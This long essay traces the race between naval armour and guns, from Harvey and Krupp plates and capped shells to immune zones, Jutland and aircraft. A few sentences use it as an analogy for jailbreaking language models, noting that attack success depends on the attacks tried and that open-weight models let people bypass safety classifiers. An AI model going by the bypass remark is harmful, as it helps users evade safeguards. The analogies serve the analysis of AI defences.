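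The first full-sized attempt took place at the Washington Navy Yard in January 1891. After about a hundred hours in the furnace, the plate had fused with the sand and bricks around it. Two yokes of oxen failed to move it, and a large gang of men with levers and tackle took five hours to drag it out, by which time it had lost much of its heat. The plate curled up like a saucer under the water, but it resisted shells remarkably well. Manufacturers later dealt with the curling by spraying both sides.

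The German firm Krupp made two improvements in about 1893. It added chromium to nickel steel, which made the steel harder without making it very brittle, and it hardened roughly the front third of the plate, compared with about an inch in Harvey's process. Workers buried the plate in clay with its face exposed and heated the face fast. When the heat needed for hardening had reached 30 to 40% of the way through, they pulled the plate out and sprayed it with water. The usual product, which also had extra carbon in its face, is known as Krupp cemented armour. British makers bought the rights in 1895 and American makers in 1898.

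How much better the hard-faced plates were is disputed.

| Armour | Introduced | Figure of merit in Breemer | Figure of merit implied by the 1937 manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel steel | 1889 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Harvey | 1890–91 | about 2.0 | about 1.55 |
| Krupp cemented | about 1893 | about 2.3 to 2.7 | about 1.7 |

Naval Ordnance and Gunnery's *Armor and Penetration* (1957), a later US Navy textbook, supports the lower figures, rating Harvey armour as equal to iron 1.5 times as thick. Some of the disagreement may come from the shells. *Perforation of Face-Hardened Armor* (1897), an article on firing trials at the US Navy's proving ground at Indian Head, Maryland, found hard-faced plates at least 35% better than nickel steel on average, but only 20% better against the new capped shells. If nickel steel has a figure of merit of 1.3, these results give hard-faced plates figures of about 1.75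 and 1.55, and the second is the manual's figure for Harvey armour. The Indian Head article also found that the gain over plain steel varied with thickness, from 80% for plates of four or five inches to only about 45% for very thick ones.

A plate's figure of merit therefore depends on the type of shell used to test it. The success rate of attacks on a language model likewise depends on which attacks the testers tried.

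### How a hard face breaks a shell

To explain how hard-faced armour breaks a shell, the Indian Head article favours a theory from Lieutenant A. A. Ackerman of the US Navy. In this theory, the hard face can't stretch or flow, so it passes the force of the blow to the tough back and spreads it over a wide area. At first the face only bends inwards slightly. The shell meets the resistance of a large part of the plate at once and stops suddenly, while its momentum keeps pushing from behind. It bulges near the shoulder, where the pointed head joins the body, and then splits along its length. The article rejects the explanation many people accepted at the time, that the hard face shattered the shell's point and the rest of the shell then crumbled from the front.

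This explains why a shell could do almost no damage at one speed but get through at a somewhat higher one. A 5-inch shell at 1,522 feet per second hardly marked a four-inch hard-faced plate, but a similar shell at 1,977 feet per second just pierced it. The slower shell had 59% of the faster one's energy, enough to make a deep hole in soft iron.

Hard-faced plates could still break. Two shells hit a 12½-inch plate from a batch for the battleship *Kearsarge*, and one of them left a deep crack in its back. An 850-pound shell then hit the same plate at 1,932 feet per second. The shell broke into 79 pieces, none of which got through, but the plate broke into three.

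### A formula for penetration

Krupp proposed a formula in about 1896 for hard-faced plates:

*p* · *v*² = 5,800 · *a* · *e*²

Here *p* is the shell's weight in kilograms, *v* is its speed on impact in metres per second, *a* is its diameter in centimetres, and *e* is the thickness of plate, in centimetres, that it can just pierce. The equation has the same form as the simple model of a shot punching out a plug of iron, with a constant chosen to suit hard-faced steel.

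One of the plates in Krupp's own trials can serve as a check. The shell was 12 inches across (30.5 cm), weighed 716 pounds (325 kg) and struck at 2,107 feet per second (642 m/s). The formula gives

*e*² = (325 × 642²) / (5,800 × 30.5) ≈ 757

so *e* is about 27.5 cm, or 10.8 inches. In fact that speed was just enough to pierce a plate 13.8 inches thick. The formula underestimated the shell by more than a fifth.

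The Indian Head article made the same complaint about Krupp's formula, that it overestimated the resistance of thick plates. A German officer reported in April 1896 that Krupp did not yet know whether the formula applied to thick plates, because nobody had pierced one.

Energy may also be the wrong measure of a shell's ability to pierce hard-faced armour. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, has a modern formula in which penetration rises with speed to the power of 1.21 but with weight, at a fixed diameter, only to the power of 0.2. Doubling the shell's weight then adds about 15% to the thickness it can pierce. If penetration depended only on energy, it would add about 52%. The site's explanation is that only the front of the shell has time to affect whether the face breaks.

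### The capped shell

The cap was a cheap way to help shells pierce hard-faced armour, although intuitively a soft cap should make them worse at it. The version the US Navy adopted was a small cylinder of soft steel, half as wide as the shell, that fitted over the point and had a little lubricant inside.

Some people thought the cap worked as a buffer, softening the shock to the shell. The Indian Head article objects that if the cap did only this, firing an uncapped shell more slowly would have the same benefit. Isaac G. Johnson, the American who patented the cap, thought it held the shell's point together from the sides, but the article doubts that such soft metal could support such hard metal.

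Its own explanation is that the cap weakens the plate. The cap hits first and bends the hard face inwards to its limit, destroying itself. When the point arrives a moment later, the face is already strained and gives way locally, so the shell doesn't meet the resistance of the whole plate at once. Two experiments supported this. A thick-walled hollow cap worked as well as a solid one, though it could hardly have supported the point. Russian testers also found that a hard-faced plate became easier to pierce when they put a thin sheet of wrought iron over it, presumably because the sheet acted as a cap fixed to the plate instead of the shell.

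The US Navy's 1957 textbook also states that the cap strains the plate in advance, and adds that the cap protects the shell by spreading the shock around the nose instead of letting it fall on the tip. By then the caps were made of hardened steel, so the two explanations may partly concern different caps.

The capped shell can't have been in general use by the early 1880s, when Breemer dates it, though someone may have tried one by then. The US Navy was still comparing types of cap in the mid-1890s and had decided by 1897 to fit them to all its armour-piercing shells. The armour that made caps necessary dates only from about 1890. According to Breemer, Britain did not start testing steel shells until 1884.

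Caps reduced the efficiency of hard-faced armour by at least 15%, and navies could fit them to shells they already had. Recovering the loss required thicker or better plates, which in practice meant new ships. The attacker therefore had the advantage, because it could upgrade existing equipment and the defender could not. With language models, the developer is the defender and can also upgrade a system already in use, by changing the classifiers around the model.

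By 1908 a good capped shell could pierce the best armour with plenty of energy left. *Engineering Wonders of the World* describes a trial that January at Shoeburyness, a British proving ground, in which a shell from the firm Hadfield went through 12 inches of Krupp cemented armour, three feet of oak, sacks of cement and a bank of sand, then dented the steel plates beyond. The testers recovered it undamaged except for the loss of its cap.

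Armour made no comparable advance. Its large gains in quality had all come between 1876 and the mid-1890s. *Armour Plate*, a later supplement to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, found no substantial change in manufacture since 1910. The 1937 manual estimated that Krupp armour had improved by possibly 10% since its early days.

### Whether guns and armour kept pace

Breemer's table of British naval guns allows a rough test of whether guns and armour grew at the same pace. It lists how much armour each new gun could pierce and how much ships typically carried at the time. Dividing one by the other gives the ratios in the last column.

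| Gun and year of design | What it could pierce | Typical armour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-inch, 1865 | 10 in. iron at 1,000 yards | 6 in. iron | 1.7 |
| 10-inch, 1868 | 12 in. iron at 1,000 yards | 9 in. iron | 1.3 |
| 12-inch, 1871 | 15 in. iron at 1,000 yards | 12 in. iron | 1.25 |
| 16-inch, 1878 | 22 in. iron at 2,000 yards | 24 in. iron | 0.9 |
| 16.25-inch, 1885 | 19 in. compound at 2,000 yards | 18 in. compound | 1.1 |
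| 13.5-inch, 1888 | 17 in. compound at 2,000 yards | 20 in. compound | 0.85 |
| 12-inch, 1894 | 18 in. Harvey at 3,000 yards | 9 in. Harvey | 2.0 |
| 12-inch, 1903 | 20 in. Krupp at 2,000 yards | 9 in. Harvey | about 2.8 |
| 12-inch, 1904 | 17 in. Krupp at 3,000 yards | 11 in. Krupp | 1.5 |
| 13.5-inch, 1910 | 22.9 in. Krupp at 3,000 yards | 12 in. Krupp | 1.9 |

The 1903 ratio converts Krupp armour to Harvey using Breemer's figures of merit, 2.5 and 2.0.

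Armour got much stronger. By Breemer's figures, the 12 inches of Krupp steel in 1910 were worth about 30 inches of iron, five times the six inches of 1865. By the lower figures in the 1937 manual, they were worth 20 inches, or three and a half times as much. Over the same period the ratio of penetration to armour went from 1.7 to 1.9, a very small change given how much both grew. Taken alone, the first and last rows are a good example of matched growth.

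In the rows between them, the ratio halved by 1878, stayed low for a decade, then more than doubled between 1888 and 1894. It ranged from 0.85 to 2.8, a band wide enough to fit almost any contest. It also left its starting level and returned only once, which is not enough to show that something was pulling it back.

Better guns were only part of the reason for the jump in the 1890s. Armour also fell behind because navies chose to take much of the benefit of better steel as thinner, lighter plates. Between 1888 and 1894 the typical armour went from 20 inches of compound to nine inches of Harvey, equivalent to a drop from 25 inches of iron to 18.

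The guns improved in quality too. The 13.5-inch gun of 1910 weighed 75 tons, compared with 110 tons for the 16.25-inch gun of 1885, but its lighter shell flew so much faster that it left the muzzle with about 16% more energy. Breemer quotes a textbook from just before the First World War that credits the progress of guns to chemistry, metallurgy and optics, which supplied better propellants, stronger barrels and better aim. Metallurgy helped both guns and armour, because the knowledge that went into hard plates also went into shells and barrels.

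The table's ranges also differ, rising from 1,000 yards to 3,000. Shells slow down as they fly, so the later guns would look even better at a common range. But navies in the 1880s did not expect to fight beyond 2,000 yards, while by the mid-1890s that distance had doubled, and by the end of the century fire at up to 10,000 yards was possible. At the ranges where crews expected to fight, the later ratios would be lower, perhaps much lower.

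The table's figure for the 12-inch gun of 1903, which is 16 inches of Krupp armour pierced at 15,000 yards, looks wrong. The very similar gun of 1904 pierced 17 inches at 3,000 yards, and a shell would lose far more than an inch of penetration over another 12,000 yards. The 15,000 may be a misprint for 5,000.

Most of the entries are also estimates, because testers fired at plates from a few hundred yards at most and used formulas to calculate the results at longer ranges. Krupp's formula was so far off in the firm's own trial that we can't safely distinguish a ratio of 0.9 from one of 1.1.

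The thickest iron, the biggest guns and all the steel armour came after France lost a war with Prussia in 1870 and cut its naval budget by a quarter. By then, Breemer writes, no responsible British leader still regarded the French navy as a likely enemy. Philip Colomb, a British admiral of the time, blamed inventors outside the navy for "forcing it to change its mind in spite of itself." Two hostile navies may have started the race, but manufacturers who sold to everyone were able to keep it going, which makes armour a somewhat better precedent for jailbreaks.

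### Ships against their own guns

Breemer goes further and states that every capital ship launched after the *Gloire* and the *Warrior* carried guns that could have sunk it. This is easy to believe for the later ships. The Indian Head article reported in 1897 that no armour yet made could withstand a 13-inch shell fired at the new service speed from within 2,500 yards and striking squarely. The *Kearsarge*, whose 12½-inch plate had broken a shell into 79 pieces, carried 13-inch guns.

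But two rows of Breemer's table contradict him. The 16-inch gun of 1878, the type the *Inflexible* carried, could pierce 22 inches of iron at 2,000 yards, and the ship had 24 inches of iron armour.

The table makes the *Inflexible* look better protected than it was, probably because its 24 inches of armour were two 12-inch plates with teak between them. Plates thicker than about 14 inches were hard to make well. By the square law, two separate 12-inch plates resist only as much as a single 17-inch plate, and the figures from Spezia suggest that this is about right. Appletons gives the energy needed to pierce 14 inches of iron as 230 foot-tons per inch of circumference. From this the square law predicts 286 for a 12-inch plate followed by a 10-inch one, and Appletons gives the actual figure as 275. The ship's guns could therefore very likely have pierced its own armour.

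The other exception, which is harder to dismiss, is the 13.5-inch gun of 1888. It could pierce 17 inches of compound armour at 2,000 yards, but ships then typically had 20 inches. A ship with that gun and 20 inches of armour was safe from shells like its own at the longest range at which anyone then expected to fight, though perhaps not at much closer range.

Calling a ship "sinkable" because a shell could get through its plate is an overstatement. The table's figures are for the thickest armour and assume a solid hit. To sink the ship, the shell would also have to burst inside it and do enough damage to let the sea in or set off the ammunition.

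## Limited weight and partial protection on battleships

A plate protects only what is behind it, and no battleship could carry its thickest plates everywhere. A ship floats only if it weighs no more than the water its hull can push aside. Each ton of armour therefore takes the place of a ton of guns, ammunition, engines or fuel, unless the builder makes the ship bigger. The US Navy's *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* (1957) calls all armour dead weight, because heavy side plates hang from the ship's frame and strain it without making it stronger.

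Breemer gives figures for two British ships, twenty years apart.

| | *Warrior*, 1861 | *Inflexible*, 1881 |
|---|---|---|
| Thickest armour | 4½ inches of iron | 24 inches of iron |
| Weight of armour | 950 tons | 3,275 tons |
| Share of the ship's total weight | about 10% | about 28% |
| Share of the hull covered | 60% | 30% |

These figures imply that the whole ship grew by only about a quarter. The weight of armour more than tripled, but the protected share of the hull halved. On the *Inflexible*, side armour covered only the part of the hull that held the guns, ammunition and machinery.

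The guns and their turrets added a lot of weight too. The *Inflexible* had four 80-ton guns in two turrets of 750 tons each. Although the turrets were nearly 34 feet across, the crew had no room to load the guns inside them. French designers saved weight with the barbette, a fixed ring of armour with a rotating gun that fired over the top. It was light enough for ships with high sides, but it left the gun and its crew exposed to splinters.

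Breemer estimates that if guns had stopped improving, better steel would have cut the weight of a warship's armour by the early 1890s to about a third of its 1870s level. In practice, armour still took up a quarter or more of the ship's weight. Plates had become thinner, so some of that weight must have gone into covering more of the hull. A typical battleship of the time had light armour along the whole waterline, a thick belt beside the engines and magazines (the ammunition stores), and a medium belt above that.

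### All or nothing

HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 that set the pattern for later ones, still had graded armour of this kind. Its main belt was 11 inches thick, its upper belt eight inches and its armoured deck 1¾ inches. Naval Gazing's *Armor Part 3*, from a blog on naval history, explains that the upper belt was meant to keep out light shells and make heavy ones explode early, so that the deck could catch the fragments. This worked as long as shells exploded as soon as they pierced a plate. Soon after designers had settled the *Dreadnought*'s armour, gunmakers developed delayed fuses, which let a shell travel into the ship before it burst.

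The US Navy was the first to redesign its armour accordingly, with the battleship *Nevada*, whose construction began in 1912. Under its "all or nothing" scheme, the parts that kept the ship afloat and fighting got the thickest armour possible, and the rest got at most thin plating against splinters. The designers reasoned that crews firing at long range could not choose where their shells would hit, so they would mostly use armour-piercing ones. Medium armour would set off the fuses of these shells without stopping them. According to NavWeaps, the armoured section of the hull had to be buoyant enough to keep the ship afloat with both ends flooded.

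In trials in February 1921, the British fired at the former German battleship *Baden*, which had graded armour, with 13¾ inches on the main belt, 10 inches above that and seven inches higher up. The Admiralty's *Progress in Gunnery Material, 1921* (1921) reports that HMS *Terror* fired 17 heavy shells from 500 yards. The crew used reduced charges so that the shells struck as fast as they would have from 15,500 yards, and the testers tilted the *Baden* about 11 degrees to imitate the angle of a falling shell.

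One armour-piercing shell passed above the thick, heavy main belt and went through the 10-inch armour. It burst 38 feet further on, damaged three boiler rooms and disabled two boilers. Another shell of the same type struck the 10-inch armour under almost the same conditions, but its fuse acted after only seven feet. An inner wall about an inch thick stopped the fragments, and the ship's vital parts suffered practically no damage.

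Medium armour was therefore quite useful against shells with bad fuses but nearly useless against those with good ones. A designer who left it out was assuming that the enemy had good shells. Britain assumed this for the battleships it designed in 1921 and again for the later *Nelson* class.

The Second World War provided some evidence for the all-or-nothing scheme, though NavWeaps cautions that there were few test cases. HMS *Hood*, which had graded armour, was probably sunk by a shell that passed through its thinner upper belt into a magazine. The upper belt of the German *Bismarck* set off armour-piercing shells that wrecked much of the ship above its armoured deck.

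### The immune zone

At short range a shell flies almost flat and hits a ship's side at high speed. At long range it is slower, but it falls steeply and may come down on the deck. A gun can therefore pierce the side armour if it is too close, or the deck armour if it is too far away. The immune zone is the band of ranges in between, where a given gun and shell can pierce neither. It runs from *r*₁, the shortest range at which the side armour holds, to *r*₂, the longest at which the deck armour holds. If *r*₁ is greater than *r*₂, the ship has no immune zone against that gun and shell.

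The US Navy adopted this measure in 1929 and used it to compare designs. *Armor Part 3* gives figures from studies for the *North Carolina* class in the 1930s, calculated against an American 14-inch gun:

| | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Side armour | 12.25 inches | 14 inches |
| Deck armour | 4.5 inches | 5.25 inches |
| Weight of side and deck protection | 12,374 tons | 13,205 tons |
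| Immune zone | 24,100 to 27,000 yards | 20,700 to 30,000 yards |

The second design's protection weighed 7% more and its zone was more than three times as wide, although the designs differed in other ways that may have affected the weights. The zone is the gap between two ranges, so when it is narrow, a small gain at each end widens it greatly. A slightly better shell can narrow it just as sharply.

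That happened to the next class, the *South Dakota*, which the US Navy designed to withstand 16-inch guns. According to Naval Gazing's *The South Dakota Class* (2019), an upright belt would have had to be 15½ inches thick, which was too heavy for a ship that a treaty limited to 35,000 tons. The designers used a belt of about 12.2 inches instead and sloped it by 19 degrees, with its lower edge further inside the ship. A falling shell then had to take a longer path through the metal:

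path = *t* / cos(*s* + *f*)

where *t* is the thickness of the plate, *s* its slope from upright and *f* the angle at which the shell is falling. If the shell falls at 26 degrees, its path through the sloped belt is 12.2 / cos 45°, or about 17¼ inches. Its path through an upright 15½-inch belt is 15.5 / cos 26°, which is also about 17¼ inches. Against a shell flying flat, the sloped belt is worth only 12.9 inches, so the slope helps mainly at long range.

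The new protection also caused problems elsewhere in the ship. The Panama Canal limited the width to 108 feet, so the belt had to go inside the hull, where it did less to keep a damaged ship stable. The new protection also weighed more per foot of length, so the designers shortened the armoured part by 75 feet. This left the crew cramped and meant fitting more powerful engines into 16 feet less space.

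In 1939, the year construction of the *South Dakota* began, the US Navy's own Bureau of Ordnance developed a 16-inch shell that was 20% heavier. History of War's *Second South Dakota class battleships* gives the immune zone against both shells. It cites no source, and *The South Dakota Class* says the original requirement started at 21,000 yards, not 18,000. But Naval Gazing's *Armor Part 4* gives similar figures for the *Iowa* class, which had almost the same armour.

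| Ship | Weight of shell | Immune zone | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| *South Dakota* | 2,250 pounds | 18,000 to 30,000 yards | 12,000 yards |
| *South Dakota* | 2,700 pounds | 20,500 to 26,400 yards | 5,900 yards |
| *Iowa* | 2,240 pounds | 17,600 to 31,200 yards | 13,600 yards |
| *Iowa* | 2,700 pounds | 20,400 to 26,700 yards | 6,300 yards |

A heavier shell leaves the same gun more slowly, so it must follow a higher arc to reach a given distance and hits the deck more steeply. It also loses less speed in flight, so it can pierce the side from further away. The zone therefore shrank from both ends, to half its former width.

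All these figures are for American guns, because the US Navy usually tested its designs against the guns its own ships carried. *Armor Part 4* states that no other navy made such strong shells, so the *South Dakota* may have been better protected against real enemies than the table shows. The *Iowa* had a longer and more powerful 16-inch gun. Against that gun firing the heavy shell, the ship's zone was only 3,800 yards wide, so Breemer's claim that every battleship could be sunk by its own guns was true of the *Iowa* at most ranges but not all.

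### Whether an immune zone is a fixed balance

If two ships with the *South Dakota*'s armour fired the lighter shell at each other from 25,000 yards, neither could pierce the other's main armour. If one captain closed to 15,000 yards, both ships would become vulnerable, which would help that captain only if their ship had the better gunners.

Suppose one ship gets the heavier shell. It can now pierce the other ship's side at 19,000 yards and its deck at 28,000 yards. Its own armour holds at both ranges because the enemy is still firing the old shell. Its navy has gained by changing only its shell, so the original balance was stable only if neither side could make a better one.

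An attacker could also leave the zone by getting closer, which required no new equipment. NavWeaps notes that the idea left open how a captain was to reach the right range and stay there. The idea suited fights that began in daylight at the horizon. At night or in bad weather, ships often met at such close range that no practical thickness of armour would have protected them.

The *South Dakota* had its hardest fight at night, off Guadalcanal in November 1942. The official report lists 26 hits, according to NavWeaps' *South Dakota Damage Analysis*, one by a 14-inch shell and the rest by shells of eight inches or less. Most did little damage as they passed through the unarmoured upper parts of the ship. This is good evidence for the all-or-nothing scheme against such shells, but the battle didn't test an immune zone calculated for 16-inch shells at long range. The ship also lost its unarmoured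 radar, which reduced its ability to fight even though its vital parts were intact.

Even inside the zone, a shell that failed to pierce the armour could bend plates and start leaks. The zone offered protection from a single disastrous hit, but only if the enemy used a particular gun and shell at particular ranges. This guarantee was useful but much weaker than a fixed balance. Han and Zhu's "local equilibrium" for jailbreaks has a similar limitation, because it covers only messages similar to one that has already failed.

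### From the proving ground to the sea

Hitting a target at sea was harder than on a proving ground, where the plate was fixed at a known distance and the gun crew was in no danger. In British trials with early steam warships, one of the navy's best gun crews hit a stationary target 3,000 yards away with only about one shot in ten, even in clear weather and on smooth water.

Whether a gun could pierce a plate seldom decided early battles between armoured ships. At Hampton Roads, Virginia, in March 1862, the American ironclads *Monitor* and *Virginia* fired at each other for hours at close range, and neither pierced the other's armour. The *Monitor*'s crew had orders to use only half the powder that its guns later proved able to withstand. In 1866, at Lissa in the Adriatic, an Austrian ironclad rammed and sank the Italian *Re d'Italia*. According to Breemer, the poor accuracy of guns led people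 in the late 1860s to believe the ram was the weapon of the future.

Bigger guns could pierce thicker armour but fired less often. The U.S. Naval Institute's *South Carolina Sisters* reports that around 1880 the only guns able to pierce heavy armour were so slow that some experts thought them largely ineffective against ships. The battle of the Yalu, between Japan and China in 1894, supported this view. Three Japanese cruisers each carried a 12.6-inch gun meant for China's two armoured battleships, but each gun fired only a few shots. Smaller, faster-firing guns hit the battleships many times and started fires, but they did not pierce the thickest armour, and both battleships survived.

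Japan destroyed most of a Russian fleet at Tsushima in 1905, although Naval Gazing's *Shells at Jutland* (2019) reports that no Japanese shell pierced a Russian ship's main belt. The Japanese relied heavily on shells that carried more explosive and pierced less armour, and these set fire to the lightly protected upper parts of the Russian ships. Russian armour-piercing shells pierced armour reasonably well but then failed to explode, so a test that measured only penetration would have ranked them above the Japanese shells.

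British officers took Tsushima as a guide to future battles. They planned to fire shells carrying more explosive at long range and save the armour-piercing ones for finishing off the enemy at close range, so they tested armour-piercing shells only against plates struck squarely. But German battleships had heavier armour in critical places than the Russian ships at Tsushima and were less likely to burn. Expected battle ranges also grew, so shells would strike at steeper angles.

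The two fleets met at Jutland, in the North Sea, in May 1916. Seventeen heavy British shells struck German armour more than nine inches thick:

- One pierced it and exploded inside.
- Five made holes, often at a joint between plates, but did little or no damage behind the armour.
- Seven failed to make a hole.
- Three bounced off.
- One was a high-explosive shell not meant for thick armour.

Armour of six to nine inches did nearly as well, with only three of another 17 shells getting through cleanly. These results, too, show that medium armour could be worth its weight when the enemy's shells were poor.

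The faults should not have been a complete surprise. Admiral Jellicoe, who commanded the British fleet, had earlier been in charge of its guns and ammunition. Jutland 1916's *The Long range Battle and Shell debate* states that he knew the armour-piercing shells were ineffective beyond 10,000 yards, where they struck at more than 20 degrees from square. He had asked for more realistic trials in 1910, but Jutland 1916 reports that the navy thought them too expensive. Prices from 1921 suggest why, since a heavy shell cost about £120 but each one fired at thick armour in trials used up about £2,000 worth of plate.

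*Shells at Jutland* reports that the navy often accepted batches of shells that had failed even its easy tests. The two main manufacturers earned most of their money from exports, had little interest in paying for better shells in peacetime, and hindered the testing of existing ones.

After Jutland, a committee found that the 15-inch armour-piercing shell broke up against a plate only six inches thick if it struck at 20 degrees. Captain Frederic Dreyer, whom Jellicoe put in charge of ordnance, found that almost every part needed changing. The caps were too soft and came off when the shell struck at an angle, the bodies often broke, the explosive tended to go off on impact, and the fuses had no effective delay. His team replaced them all. The new test for a 15-inch shell was a 10-inch plate at 20 degrees. The first new shells reached the fleet in April 1918, nearly two years after the battle.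 They had replaced almost all the old ones by the end of the war in November, but Britain never used them in a fleet battle.

Poor shells probably do not fully explain what happened at Jutland. The Admiralty argued that the British had scored too few hits, and that German shells had also failed to pierce armour thicker than six inches. Jellicoe's side replied that the largest German shells were only 12-inch, while many British shells were 13.5-inch or 15-inch and should have done better. The two sides also disagreed about why three British battlecruisers, fast ships with thinner armour, had blown up. Jellicoe blamed the armour, while the Admiralty blamed crews for ignoring basic ammunition safety rules. According to *Shells at Jutland*, historians have mostly agreed with Jellicoe about the shells and with the Admiralty about the battlecruisers.

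The *Baden* trials confirmed that the new shells were much better, but the fuses were still erratic. Among standard armour-piercing shells with the same delay fuse, one burst three feet after impact and another after 53 feet. A third pierced the front of a turret and did not explode. A shell could pierce the armour and still do little harm if its fuse acted too early, too late or not at all.

A badly chosen test could also hold back armour. *Armor Part 4* reports that between the wars, British and German makers made their plates about 25% more resistant, but American makers did not. A plate passed the American test if the shell did not come through whole and able to explode. As American shells got stronger, makers thickened the hard layer of their plates to break the shells. These plates were better at damaging shells but more likely to let the damaged shell through.

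## Torpedoes, aircraft and shaped charges

The thick armour on a battleship's side ended a few feet below the waterline. Water slows a shell so quickly that designers saw little reason to protect the hull further down, and they had no weight to spare for it. A weapon that damaged the hull there didn't need to pierce the armour. People who want harmful help from AI can similarly get round classifiers by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately.

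### The torpedo and the price of an ironclad

In 1866 the English engineer Robert Whitehead turned an Austrian naval officer's invention into the first self-propelled torpedo. He opened a factory four years later, and by 1881 about a dozen countries had bought his torpedoes. According to Breemer, the weapon appealed to a group of French naval thinkers called the Jeune École (Young School). Their leader, Admiral Théophile Aube, thought France could never outbuild Britain in ironclads, because Britain could always afford more. He wanted small, fast torpedo boats to defend the French coast and cruisers to attack British merchant ships.

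The Jeune École supported this with a cost comparison. One ironclad cost 30 million francs, which would buy as many as 14 torpedo boats. If every attacking boat was lost but one in 14 sank an ironclad, both sides would lose the same amount of money, and any higher success rate would favour France.

This comparison leaves out that the boats were barely seaworthy, so they could not replace an ironclad far from the coast. It also leaves out the fairly cheap ways that navies could respond. Navies fitted quick-firing guns, which could hit a boat before it came within the few hundred yards that early torpedoes needed. They also built "torpedo boat destroyers", larger and faster boats that hunted the small ones. Destroyers soon carried torpedoes themselves and took over the torpedo boat's job, which they did better.

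Aube became navy minister in January 1886 and held the post for 16 months. He slowed work on heavy ironclads and ordered 34 torpedo boats, 14 cruisers and the *Gymnote*, a 30-ton electric submarine that twice got through a blockading fleet in exercises in 1890. By then his successors had gone back to building ironclads.

These ships kept getting more expensive. A major British warship of 1895 cost nearly four times as much as the *Warrior*, and navies owned fewer armoured ships than they had owned wooden ships of the line. The British politician Thomas Brassey warned in 1875 that a captain would feel "almost intolerable anxiety" commanding a ship that the navy could not afford to lose.

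### What sank battleships in the First World War

Breemer counts 34 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) lost between 1914 and 1918, only four of them to gunfire from other capital ships. Naval Gazing's *List of Battleship Losses* (2020) lists 31 for the same years, probably because it uses a narrower definition, but it also attributes four to gunfire, all at Jutland. Accidents, mostly explosions of a ship's own ammunition, destroyed more capital ships than enemy guns did.

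The age of the ships makes a large difference. Dividing the 31 into older battleships and the newer types that began with the *Dreadnought* gives these totals:

| Cause of loss | Older battleships | Dreadnoughts and battlecruisers |
|---|---|---|
| Torpedo | 11 | 1 |
| Mine | 7 | 2 |
| Accident | 2 | 4 |
| Gunfire | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 11 |

Torpedoes and mines sank 21 of the 31 ships, but only three of the 11 newer ones, one fewer than gunfire did. The total is therefore weaker evidence for the Jeune École than it seems. Naval Gazing explains that navies considered the older battleships expendable and sent them on dangerous missions close to shore, most notably at the Dardanelles, the strait that leads to Istanbul. Most of the older ships also had terrible underwater protection.

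The newer ships were safer partly because admirals kept them out of danger. According to Breemer, the submarine threat kept the big British ships out of the North Sea for much of the war. At Jutland, Jellicoe did not pursue the German fleet because he feared a submarine trap. Torpedoes could therefore restrict battleships without hitting them, and a count of sinkings does not measure this effect.

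After the war, supporters of the battleship argued that German submarines had survived only because the German battle fleet protected them. If so, the battleships' guns still determined which smaller vessels could use the sea. Breemer is unconvinced, because the British needed a quite different fleet, made up of sloops, minesweepers and trawlers, to fight the submarines.

Designers also tried to make ships survive torpedo hits. They fitted bulges, rows of compartments along the outside of the hull, some empty and some full of water. These made a torpedo explode further from the ship's vital parts and absorbed some of the blast. Inside the hull, walls of tough steel could bend under the pressure without splitting. The last American battleships had up to four such walls. According to Naval Gazing, these systems took up a lot of space, which limited how far designers could improve them.

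### Aircraft and the end of heavy side armour

Between 1939 and 1945, enemy action sank 32 capital ships in service as warships, counting those that settled on the bottom of a harbour and later returned to duty. Aircraft sank 20 of them, surface ships nine and submarines three, according to a count based on Naval Gazing's list.

Torpedoes did most of the damage in 11 of the 20 losses to aircraft, and bombs in the other nine. An aircraft with torpedoes could attack the same weak part of the hull as a torpedo boat, but could arrive much faster and from much further away. Bombs fell on the deck and could be far heavier than shells, which had to be light enough for a gun to fire. The bombs that British aircraft used to sink the German battleship *Tirpitz* in 1944 weighed 12,000 pounds each, more than four times as much as the heaviest American 16-inch shell.

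Even the heaviest side armour did not help much against aircraft. The Japanese battleships *Yamato* and *Musashi* had armour belts up to 16 inches thick, but American carrier aircraft sank both with torpedoes and bombs.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the power of aircraft over a battleship at sea. Fifteen of the 20 ships were in a harbour or at anchor, including five at Pearl Harbor and three at the Italian base of Taranto, so most could not manoeuvre to avoid the attack. Naval Gazing calls the idea that capital ships had become pointless "greatly exaggerated". In its figures for all combat losses since 1904, capital ships tie with mines as the second most common cause, after aircraft, and a much higher share of the ships lost to capital ships than of those lost to aircraft were at sea. Carrier aircraft of the period also had great difficulty attacking at night or in bad weather, when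 a battleship could still fight.

Navies covered their ships with anti-aircraft guns, and late in the war the best of these used radar to aim and fired shells that burst when they came near an aircraft. Fighters could stop attackers further out, but needed carriers. *Royal Navy Total Strength and Losses* lists 15 capital ships and seven carriers for Britain and its dominions at the start of the war, and another five capital ships and 58 carriers commissioned by August 1945. Many of the new carriers were small, so these figures overstate the shift, but carriers were clearly the priority. These navies lost five capital ships, two to submarines, two to aircraft and one to surface forces.

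American figures for the war against Japan show a similar pattern for warships of every kind. *Summaries of Japanese Shipping Losses* credits US aircraft with 242 Japanese naval vessels, submarines with 201 and surface ships with 112.

Heavy side armour went out of use because navies no longer expected to fight other battleships, and so had little reason to carry thousands of tons of plate against battleship guns. A belt could still stop heavy shells at the right ranges, but a battleship's guns reached about 20 miles and a carrier's aircraft could strike from ten times as far. Guided missiles later gave navies another reason to spend on stopping an attack before it arrived. Most modern warships have only one or two inches of armour over a few important places, as protection from splinters and light weapons.

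Navies clearly abandoned the armoured battleship, but it took a long time. Britain completed its last one in 1946, eighty years after Whitehead's torpedo. Navies had faced this alternative to gunfire for most of the time they were making their armour thicker and harder.

### Tank armour against guns

On land, guns and armour went through a similar race in about six years. Tank Archives' *Extra Protection* (2021) traces this race in German tanks. Germany designed its main medium tanks, the Panzer III and Panzer IV, in 1934 with 14.5 mm of armour, enough to stop bullets. By the invasion of Poland in September 1939, the standard was 30 mm, which Polish anti-tank guns pierced easily. From then on, the Germans kept thickening their tanks' frontal armour.

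| Year | Front armour of a German medium tank | Gun it faced | What the gun could pierce | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 30 mm | Polish 37 mm | about 40 to 55 mm | 1.3 to 1.8 |
| 1941 | 50 mm | Soviet 76 mm | 70 to 72 mm | 1.4 |
| 1943 | 80 mm | Soviet 76 mm | 70 to 72 mm | 0.9 |
| 1944 | 80 mm | Soviet 85 mm | about 100 mm | 1.25 |

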